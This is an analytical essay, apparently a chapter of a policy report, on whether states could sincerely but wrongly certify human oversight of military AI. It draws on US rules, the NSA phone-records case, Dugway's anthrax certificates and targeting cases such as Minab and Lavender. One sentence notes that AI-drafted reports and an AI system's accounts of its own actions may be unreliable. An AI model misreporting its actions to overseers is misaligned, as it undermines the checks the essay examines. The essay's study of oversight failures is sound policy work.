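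The plan borrows from civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well national authorities supervise their airlines. The aviation treaty doesn't cover military aircraft, and Trager and his co-authors leave out military AI too. They argue that private firms do most of the advanced work, that the serious risks will probably appear there first, and that military arms control will be slow. They hope the civilian scheme will test methods that might eventually apply to armed forces. The trade penalty would probably work badly for military AI, because a state can keep its targeting software at home and lose no sales.

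It is also hard to say where civilian AI ends. Trager and colleagues define it as everything except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, but they write that the distinction depends on how people apply the technology. A commercial model that an army buys is civilian by the first definition and military by the second. This will be common in the United States, where President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. An international body could certify the country where a company trains its model without learning what the army does with it.

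Nobody seems to have developed a scheme in which a state would vouch to other states for the oversight of its military AI. The closest thing is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, but its attestations would go to Congress. The defence secretary would have to review every weapon in use that relies on AI to recommend or attack targets, and attest in writing to six congressional committees whether each one complied with the law. He would have to stop using any system he could not vouch for, and report twice a year on each system in the field whose compliance he could not certify.

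The bill has two gaps that any international version would need to close. The attestation would cover the rules on design, testing and forbidden uses but not the bill's section on approval by senior officials, so the secretary could truthfully attest that a weapon complied even if no senior official had approved it. The twice-yearly report would list only failures, so a weapon might be missing from it because nobody had told the secretary about it, and Congress would naturally assume that the weapon was in order.

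The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft rules two days after Schiff introduced his bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee took most of the text from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

### The American directive

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, which Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, approved in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. The directive therefore does not ban weapons that find and attack targets on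 their own. A US government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that suits every situation.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the weapon both times. The undersecretary for research joins them for the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition for the second. A working group advises them, with members from their offices and the department's legal, AI and testing offices. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need".

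Congress provides the only regular check from outside the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws that require the defence secretary to report to Congress each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, to notify it within 30 days of changes to the directive, and to tell it about waivers. Foreign governments and the public learn much less. DefenseScoop (2023), a news site that covers the Pentagon, reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review, were in it or would enter it later.

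NSPM-11 also gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A government that certified compliance with its own directive could therefore be certifying something different each year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline, and foreign governments could not judge compliance with rules they had not seen.

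The Senate committee's draft would make the review process law and specify in more detail what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would also have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. These requirements are much easier to check than "appropriate" judgment.

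### Promises between states

On 9 November 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. By the Congressional Research Service's count, 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing governments promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the military uses of AI with the gravest consequences, to test systems rigorously and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, does not require governments to report on whether they kept these promises, and gives nobody the job of checking.

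On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting, but there is no treaty and no means of verification. The promise is also narrow, because a president could keep it while software produced the warning he was acting on or chose the targets. The Senate committee's draft is similarly limited. It would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

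Biden's administration had backed up the promise in 2024 with guidance that forbade national security agencies to remove humans from the president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum on national security AI and its associated guidance. A foreign government can therefore no longer point to that rule, although the rescission does not show that American nuclear policy has changed.

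In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the third international summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign. The principles include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The signatories also agreed to share information about their national oversight arrangements where consistent with national security. This is the closest states have come to agreeing to exchange certifications of their military AI, but each state decides what it can safely share, and no outside body checks what it says.

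There is currently no treaty on autonomous weapons for governments to certify compliance with. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft due by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier, and that 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject on 29 October. Three weeks later the convention's 128 members met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so a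 few governments can block what most of the others want.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has published a standard for AI, Joint Service Publication 936, that calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website. The ministry's wider policy instead uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which it would achieve by involving people in whatever way suits the context. The standard binds the ministry's staff and contractors, and the ministry enforces it itself.

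These differences in wording would matter in a certificate. The United States requires human judgment, Britain requires oversight, and 42 states at the UN talks in September 2025 called for meaningful human control. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NSPM-11 adds "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An American general who monitored a swarm of drones and recalled it after a mistake would satisfy that definition, but a diplomat from one of the 42 states would say that nobody had been in control when the drones fired.

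### Five claims

The statement "Our military AI is under human oversight" is too vague to be clearly true or false. Five narrower claims would cover most of what a foreign government wants to know, and in the United States, different people would know whether each one was true.

| Claim | What would make it false | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Every system is on a list | A unit uses one that the list omits | The army, navy and air force, each for its own systems |
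| Each system has passed a review | A system reached the field without one | The undersecretary for policy |
| A person approves each use | A weapon picks and attacks a target itself | Commanders and operators |
| That person has the time and information to refuse | Recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them | Operators, and the Pentagon's testing office |
| Someone reviews each update | A supplier changes the software and nobody looks at it | The office managing the weapon, and its supplier |

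The defence secretary or president who signed the certificate would know none of this first-hand. The undersecretary for policy works near the top of the Pentagon, many ranks above the operators.

**Every system is on a list.** The government would have to decide what counts as a system, and two honest governments could easily produce lists of very different lengths. According to Just Security, an American website on law and security, the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so a list based on it might omit a program that suggests targets to a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. But most of the rules in Schiff's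 bill do not apply to software whose only purpose is to identify potential targets.

The Pentagon has no obvious office to keep the whole list. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had created a manager for unmanned systems who would answer directly to the top of the department. In the autumn Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo has since set deadlines for firming up the plan, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Either office could track drones, but neither is a natural place to record targeting software that runs on a server.

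**Each system has passed a review.** This should be the easiest claim to check inside the government, because a senior review ought to leave a signed paper. But the directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. An accurate certificate would have to state that each system that needed a senior review had received one or had a waiver. Its accuracy would then depend on whoever decided which weapons were exempt, and the service that wanted a weapon would have an interest in that decision. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that some Pentagon AI projects do not closely follow the department's own guidelines.

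A government could certify that a person approves each use of a weapon, but the United States does not promise this. Its directive permits weapons that attack without further human involvement. An American president could therefore truthfully certify that every weapon followed the directive, and a foreign government would be wrong to conclude that a person had approved every shot.

A state that wanted to make the promise would still need to define a "use". If an officer sends twenty armed drones to patrol an area for an hour and they attack twelve vehicles, the officer may have approved one mission, twenty launches or no attacks. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill would make a named commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", which would let one decision cover many attacks. Unless the weapon kept good records, only the people in the field would know what the officer saw and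 decided.

**That person has the time and information to refuse.** Approval means little if the operator cannot keep up. Suppose that software sends an operator 120 suggested targets an hour and that checking one properly takes two minutes. He can check 30 an hour and must approve or reject the other 90 without a proper look. (These numbers are invented.) A log would accurately show that a person had approved every attack. Information matters as much as time, because an operator who sees only a marked location and a confidence score has little basis for disagreeing.

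The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's testing office, could measure in realistic trials whether operators have enough time to use their judgment and can reject a recommendation. The Arms Control Association notes that the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, though the Senate committee's draft would give it the job of checking that autonomous weapons work as expected. Schiff's bill says only that tests "may" cover operators' time and ability to reject recommendations, while it makes most of its other tests compulsory. A trial would also show only how operators behaved under test conditions, and in a war they could be more tired or handling far more targets than the testers had planned for.

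**Someone reviews each update.** A warhead changes slowly, but a supplier can alter software every week. The Congressional Research Service says that if a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, the directive requires the department to test it again. That testing is separate from a senior review. Schiff's bill would require a new review if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ" from what officials had approved. The office managing the weapon would usually be in the best position to judge which changes were material, but a new review would delay that same office's work.

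The armed forces may not know about a change in a commercial model unless the supplier tells them. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the contracts work, the Pentagon will know about every material change, though NSPM-11 does not require it to repeat the senior review.

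## Could a certification of military AI oversight be sincere yet false?

It could, and two American agencies have given similar assurances that were false. The National Security Agency (NSA) told a court for more than two years that it was following rules it was breaking every day. An Army laboratory certified that its anthrax was dead when some of it was alive. Neither agency had a secret weapons programme to protect. Some of their staff behaved badly, but most of the people who passed on these assurances seem to have believed them.

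### The phone records

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers surveillance requests in secret, allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Nearly all the records concerned people nobody was investigating, so the court let analysts search them only with phone numbers they had specific reasons to link to a terrorist target. Each time the government asked to renew the programme, it had to report how the NSA was applying this rule.

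In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), dated 2 March, Judge Reggie Walton described what had actually happened. The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and checked new call records against it every day. In August 2006 it told the court that the list contained 3,980 numbers and that all of them met the court's standard. By 15 January 2009 the list had grown to 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11 per cent, had met that standard. The NSA had been searching with unapproved numbers every day since the programme began.

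The false description began in a draft by an NSA lawyer, who had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was absolutely true. People who knew the programme did not correct it, and the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report until December 2008. According to a memorandum that the U.S. government (2009) filed with the court, Justice Department lawyers questioned the alert list after it came up at a briefing they attended at the NSA on 9 January 2009. The government notified the court six days later.

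Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts broke the rule by searching the phone records "without being aware they were doing so", using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access to these records deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five more unchecked numbers. Two others searched with 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and late January 2009, apparently with the new software installed.

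General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. The NSA's internal review later found no single cause and blamed a lack of shared understanding among the people responsible for its mission, technology and law. Emptywheel's blog post *Keith Alexander's Ignorance by Design* objects that Alexander never explained how he knew that no one fully understood the system. The objection has some force, because the NSA's legal office had approved the use of unchecked numbers. It reasoned that the rule covered only records already in the archive, a theory Walton said "strains credulity". A lawyer in the same office then wrote, in the description for the court, that the numbers qualified. The two lawyers may simply not have consulted each other, but the mistake was very convenient for the agency.

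The 31 analysts are a better example of honest error. If a supervisor had asked them in April 2008 whether they were obeying the court, they would have sincerely said yes.

Walton concluded that "no one inside or outside of the NSA" could say with adequate certainty whether it was complying, and that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The government argued that new technical controls made further action unnecessary, but he refused to accept software as proof that the problem was over. He let the NSA keep collecting records but barred its analysts from searching them for intelligence without the court's permission, except in an emergency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarises American court cases, reports that he continued the programme on 30 October 2009 and let analysts authorised to search the records share their results with other trained NSA staff.

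### The anthrax certificates

Scientists at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax bacteria and treated them with gamma rays to kill them, so that other laboratories could safely use them to develop protection against germ weapons. Staff then cultured a sample from each batch to see whether anything would grow. If nothing did, they issued a "death certificate" for the batch. They issued one for each of the 86 batches they made between 2004 and 2015.

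On 22 May 2015 a private company reported live anthrax spores in a sample from Dugway. The laboratory still had 33 of the 86 batches, and according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), new tests found live spores in 17 of them. Nobody can test the other 53. The number of places affected took months to establish. In July, CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* put it at 86 outside laboratories, but by December the Army had counted 194, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 575 shipments of live anthrax.

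The tests were too weak to support the certificates' claim that the samples contained no live spores. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Dugway cultured only 5 per cent of each sample, less than any other Defense Department laboratory, and did so soon after irradiation. If ten live spores were scattered through a batch, a 5 per cent test would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). If there were fifty, it would still miss them all about 8 per cent of the time. Testing early would make this worse if spores can recover from radiation damage, which the Army's investigators thought possible but could not establish. They also pointed out that only a test of the whole batch could guarantee that it contained no live spores, and that would leave nothing to send.

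The first review, in July 2015, blamed the protocols and concluded that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly", as quoted in Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). But in December the Army's investigators found that some staff had manipulated the certificates or filled them in carelessly, and that managers had blamed outsiders for accidents or played them down in reports to headquarters. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reported that the investigators faulted one former commander, by then a general, for minimising incidents. They could not show, however, that any of this had caused the shipments, and the science was so uncertain that careful staff might have sent live anthrax too.

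Inspectors visited only every two or three years. They read the written procedures and checked the condition of the buildings, but never reviewed how Dugway produced the anthrax. The laboratories knew when inspectors were coming, prepared extensively and cut back dangerous work for the visit. An official in Washington who asked whether the anthrax was dead would have received a certificate for every batch and a record of inspections, and would have had little reason to doubt them.

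### The Pentagon's list of its AI

To certify its military AI, a government would first need to know what AI it had. In 2020, auditors at the Department of Defense recommended that the Pentagon develop a way to account for its AI projects accurately. In April 2021, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center gave Congress an inventory of 685 budget accounts that included AI work. The centre also told Congress that the inventory was incomplete, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The inventory left out all classified AI and any AI paid for from operating and maintenance budgets, and officials could not estimate how many activities were missing.

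The department had trouble compiling the inventory mainly because AI is usually part of something else. One source was its information technology budget, whose rules exempt projects embedded in weapon systems because they are hard to identify in the accounts. So AI that helps to aim a weapon may be among the hardest kinds to find. GAO also surveyed 39 organisations in the department and found they had no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. Budget accounts also don't correspond to individual systems, since one account might pay for several programs, or for research that never reaches a soldier.

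The Pentagon has made progress since then. By August 2026, GAO had closed six of its seven recommendations, including one for common terminology and one for a plan to improve the inventory, though a plan does not make the inventory complete. The seventh, on who is responsible for what, remained open, and officials expected to finish that work by April 2027. The department had set a June 2022 deadline for its new AI office's charter, but the charter was still a draft two years later, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office…* (2024). Officials told the inspector general's staff that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's role. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that the department could not fully identify who worked on AI, so it would not have known everyone it ought to ask.

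The centre was candid with Congress, so a false certificate would be an unusual case. If a secretary of defence certified that every system was on the list, the officials who compiled it would know that this went too far. The secretary could sincerely make that claim only if the officials' caveat were lost on the way up, as often happens when papers are shortened for senior readers.

### "A human made the final decision"

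On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Its headline overstates the findings. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that AI was one of several causes, along with old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. They also said that the military had relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours.

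The AI was Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, which uses software from the company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the military's file on the site was out of date, analysts working without AI could have made the same mistake, although they might have had more time to notice it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was probably right, but he had no part in the review.

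Maven reportedly ran Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is believable, since a supplier like Anthropic knows how its model behaves in tests but may not see what an army does with it. The army sees the results but does not fully understand the model, so neither can describe the whole system. The NSA was in much the same position with its phone records.

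Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek. This does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams were working at once and planners had probably chosen some targets long before. The Pentagon could answer that question from its own records, but it has not done so publicly. It opened an inquiry into the Iran school strike in March, and CNN later found that it had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demands from Congress. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would not come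 out until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

More detailed accounts of how long people took to review targets in Gaza came in April 2024, when +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that is right, and the check caught only women marked by mistake, roughly one in ten approved targets would have been an error.

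The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. In a statement The Guardian published, it called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

The officers may have exaggerated, and outsiders cannot check their claims. But both accounts could be largely true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what people did. A general who had read only the directives could certify in good faith that analysts verified every target independently. The certification would be false if the officers did spend 20 seconds on each target.

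### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's operational testing office would be well placed to find this kind of gap. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut any functions that the law did not require. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The cyber assessment team has nine of its former ten posts, and the land warfare team has five of its former 19.

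The office also oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. GAO says several factors contributed to the drop, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the remaining staff had more programmes to cover, some in areas they did not know well.

New software often reaches soldiers through a fast-track process that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes. Two years later, GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require this oversight explicitly, including for classified programmes. Military AI is likely to be both fast-tracked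 and classified.

Other checks continue. In June 2026, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, from the Inspector General of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced that his staff would check what had become of their earlier advice on AI. It lists an earlier, classified evaluation, dated 10 February 2026, of how the agency that analyses satellite images had adopted Maven. That was 18 days before the strike on Minab, but the public does not know whether the evaluation contained any warning.

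The Pentagon may also use AI to write the assurances. Fortune (2026) reported that Pentagon officials already used AI to draft reports that Congress requires, of which there were about 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. AI may describe the paperwork well, but someone still has to check the things the paperwork is about. An AI system's reports about its own actions may also be unreliable.

### What carries over from the germ programmes

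Officials with military AI programmes to protect have some of the same reasons to misreport as Biopreparat's managers had. A programme office that reports operators rushing their reviews may lose money or have to slow down. Dugway's managers played down their accidents even though they faced nothing worse than a reprimand or a lost job. Secrecy would also make false claims harder to detect, since the 2021 inventory left out every classified system. Leaders can also avoid finding out about problems. A president who has not asked to see the Minab review can say he knows of no failure of oversight.

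There is less need for anyone to lie in a false certification of military AI oversight than there was in the Soviet declarations. A Soviet official had to write something false to pass off a germ factory as a vaccine plant. With military AI, every record could be accurate even if operators approved targets too fast to check them.

Software is also harder to track than biological agents. The CIA's shellfish toxin stayed in a storeroom, where a search could find and weigh it five years later. An officer can copy a targeting program onto another unit's computers in minutes, and an inventory would show nothing missing because the original is still in place. The second unit may not know it should report its copy. An army ordered to delete the program can show that one machine no longer has it, but not that every copy is gone.

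Different units may also run different versions. In a related case that Walton mentions, a filter meant to stop the NSA collecting too much had not worked at one site since the site opened on 30 July 2008, which the agency discovered the following January. Another system lacked a software patch that might have prevented a violation. The NSA had built both safeguards, so an official who vouched for them would have described the design correctly but not what was running.

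Some of the facts are also held outside the government. The Pentagon's testing office relies on a data repository that a contractor manages, and a supplier may know about a weakness that its contract does not require it to report. Within the government, officials who buy AI may not always pass on what they learn about it. GAO's 2026 recommendation suggests as much: after reviewing 13 AI purchases at four departments, including the Pentagon, it recommended that they systematically collect what they had learned.

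The biggest difference is that a stockpile stays the same until somebody changes it, while oversight is something people have to do again for every target. A tired officer on a night shift can do it badly after doing it well all day. Suppose that reviewers examine a target properly 99 per cent of the time, and that they handle 1,000 targets in a day. The chance that they examine every one properly is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A certificate saying that a person properly reviews every target would almost certainly be false by the first evening, even in a very good unit, and nobody would have had to hide anything. (This also means that such a breach tells a foreign government very little. It would need to know whether the failures were closer to 1 per cent or 60.)

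### Better records and real auditors

Military AI may leave much better evidence than the germ programmes did. A targeting system can record every suggestion, who approved it and how many seconds they took. Iraq could not prove what it had blown up in 1991, and Dugway cannot retest 53 batches that it no longer has, but the NSA could establish that 31 analysts had used 2,373 numbers over five particular days. A government with records like that could discover and measure its own mistake, which no Soviet leader could have done by reading Biopreparat's returns.

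This is probably the best reason to think honest mistakes about military AI need not last long, but someone has to look at the records. The NSA could have examined its own computer systems at any time in the more than two years it was misinforming the court, yet the truth came out after lawyers from another department attended a briefing. Logs also contain only what their designers chose to record. A log that recorded approvals but not times would not show the 20-second reviews that the officer in Gaza described.

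Elected governments also have auditors who can contradict them. GAO's staff publicly described the gaps in the inventory and the cuts to the testing office, and Walton told the NSA in writing that he no longer trusted it. Auditors can also decline to give an opinion. The DoW Inspector General did so again on the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 accounts because the department could not produce enough reliable evidence, and listed 26 serious weaknesses. If Congress asked the same office to examine a certificate about AI, the office could likewise decline to endorse it.

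Auditors have limits, though. Dugway's inspectors missed the problem for years, until a customer found it. Auditors who examine Maven have to classify their report, and the government decides when to publish the inquiry into Minab. A foreign government would have to trust auditors whose most relevant work it could not read. In states without independent auditors, officials could deceive their leaders more easily, so the leaders' certificates would deserve less weight even if they were sincere.

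Some governments that want to use AI weapons freely will lie about their oversight, so sceptics could argue that sincerity is the wrong thing to worry about. But false assurances can also arise without a leader lying, as they did with the NSA's managers and Dugway's inspectors. A government that is trying to keep its promise has the most reason to find out whether it is failing.

### Which claims could be honestly wrong?

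That depends on what the official certifies. An official who certifies that each weapon has a signed review can have somebody count the signatures, so the claim is unlikely to stay false for long unless someone is lying. An official could easily certify in good faith that a list includes every system when it does not. A certification that a person approves each attack will often be true but give a foreign government little information.

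A certificate is most likely to be sincere but false when it states that operators have the time and information to refuse a recommendation. A leader could get this wrong if he relied on written rules and approval logs, nobody timed the reviews during real operations, and the people who knew the pace of work had no good reason to report it. All three conditions could exist in the United States today, and the smaller testing office makes them more likely than they were in early 2025.

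An official can honestly claim ignorance only until he learns the truth. Alexander could plausibly say in December 2008 that he thought the NSA was following the court's rules, but he could no longer say so in February 2009. If Bloomberg described the Pentagon's review of Minab accurately, an official who has read the review could no longer sincerely certify that people always check what the software recommends, though a president who has never asked to see it still could.

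## What would make such a certification more reliable?

A leader can vouch for his officials more reliably if he can check their claims by means they do not control. Auditors who can see every programme would probably help most, especially if they worked from records that nobody could secretly change. Penalties, amnesties and protection for insiders mainly affect what officials are willing to tell the auditors. Foreign inspectors would reassure other governments in a way that domestic auditors cannot, but armed forces resist them much more strongly.

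### Auditors with every clearance

An inspector general audits a government department from inside it. To check a certificate about military AI, the inspector would need clearance for every compartment and would have to report to someone outside the chain of officials who supplied the facts.

Governments have not always given auditors access to secret programmes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to run a surveillance programme, but the agency's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002. The NSA's general counsel said that Bush would not allow the inspector general to be briefed. According to emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, the inspector general's office later suggested that Bush had been waiting for a permanent inspector general, but one had taken up the post four months before August.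 A law should guarantee auditors access to every programme, so that it does not depend on the leader's permission.

Access is little use to an auditor who has never heard of a programme. Nathan Gordon said he would have listed the CIA's shellfish toxin if anybody had asked him for a list. A government could refuse to pay for any programme until the inspector general had it on his register, since even a secret programme needs money. (This would be harder than it sounds at the Pentagon, where budget accounts do not correspond to individual AI systems.)

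General Pierre Steyn's inquiry in South Africa is an encouraging precedent, since F.W. de Klerk learned from it in only a few months what his own officers had left out.

The main cost is staff. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A government audit office would face the same competition for staff. Each auditor with full clearance could also betray the secrets, so the team would have to be small and could examine only a sample of the work. The inspector general should send his report to the leader and the legislature at the same time, because either might be tempted to withhold it.

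### Insiders

Auditors can examine only what they think to look for, but insiders can tell them where to look, as an officer did with the CIA's toxin. A protected channel would let an operator or engineer contact the cleared auditor directly without asking a superior, and the law would forbid reprisals.

Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their ways of verifying AI agreements. They think these programmes need little preparation, but that the results depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person who knows of a breach has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that somebody reports it is about 64 per cent. If only three know, as with the CIA's poisons, it is about 6 per cent. (The 2 per cent is invented, and colleagues who are loyal to each other will not decide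 independently.) Whistleblowers should therefore be more likely to expose rushed target reviews, which every operator on the shift knows about, than a small secret store.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends interviews. Private interviews with thirty operators chosen by lot may protect honest ones better than a hotline does, because nobody but the auditor can tell which of the thirty complained. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time, but interviews are one of the cheaper remedies.

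### Penalties and corrections

Criminal liability for false certificates would deter lying only if somebody could catch the liar. When Eduard Shevardnadze offered criminal penalties in 1990, the officials running the illegal programme also controlled the evidence.

The law should punish false certification but spare officials who report a failure in time, because punishing confession encourages concealment. It should also cover deliberate ignorance, because an official who could go to prison for signing what he knows to be false has a reason to avoid finding out. Some officials will hedge every sentence or refuse to sign, which is a nuisance, but a leader can learn more from a refusal than from a routine signature.

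An amnesty reduces what officials lose by confessing. It needs a deadline, or officials will wait until an audit is imminent. It also needs better auditing afterwards. In the earlier example of the official deciding whether to hide something, an amnesty that removed everything he would lose by confessing would leave him gaining 2 from concealment against an expected penalty of 2, so he might still hide it.

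States sometimes correct their declarations. In January 2004, Libya joined the chemical weapons ban, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces. Libya declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent and several thousand empty aerial munitions, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons*, but left out munitions that it had already filled with mustard. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW on 1 November that they had found more stocks, according to Horner's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* (2011). They filed a formal declaration on 28 November, and inspectors came in January 2012 to check the types and quantities (OPCW, 2012).

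The day after Libya filed the declaration, the treaty's members gave it more time to destroy its weapons. The destruction plant had broken down that February, so the extension was hardly a reward, but the members evidently did not hold Gaddafi's false declaration against his successors. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* judged that Libya's openness had strengthened confidence in its intentions, even though the discovery made the true size of the stockpile less certain.

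Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013. Bashar al-Assad's government amended its first declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), a commentator's blog post, attributes amendments to discoveries by investigators. When Syria missed a 90-day deadline to settle the matter, the other members suspended its voting rights, and it then cooperated even less. OPCW (2026) reported in February that 19 of the 26 problems its staff had raised since 2014 were still open. That May, with the help of Syria's new government, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites Assad had never declared, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

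In both countries the real progress came from new rulers who had no reason to protect the men who had lied. South Korea, which the IAEA criticised but did not refer to the Security Council, also mostly admitted to things done under earlier governments. So there is little evidence that leniency would persuade leaders to correct their own false statements. A sensible rule would waive penalties only if the government corrected the error before inspectors found it and explained how it happened. By Al-Bab's account, many of Syria's amendments would have failed that test.

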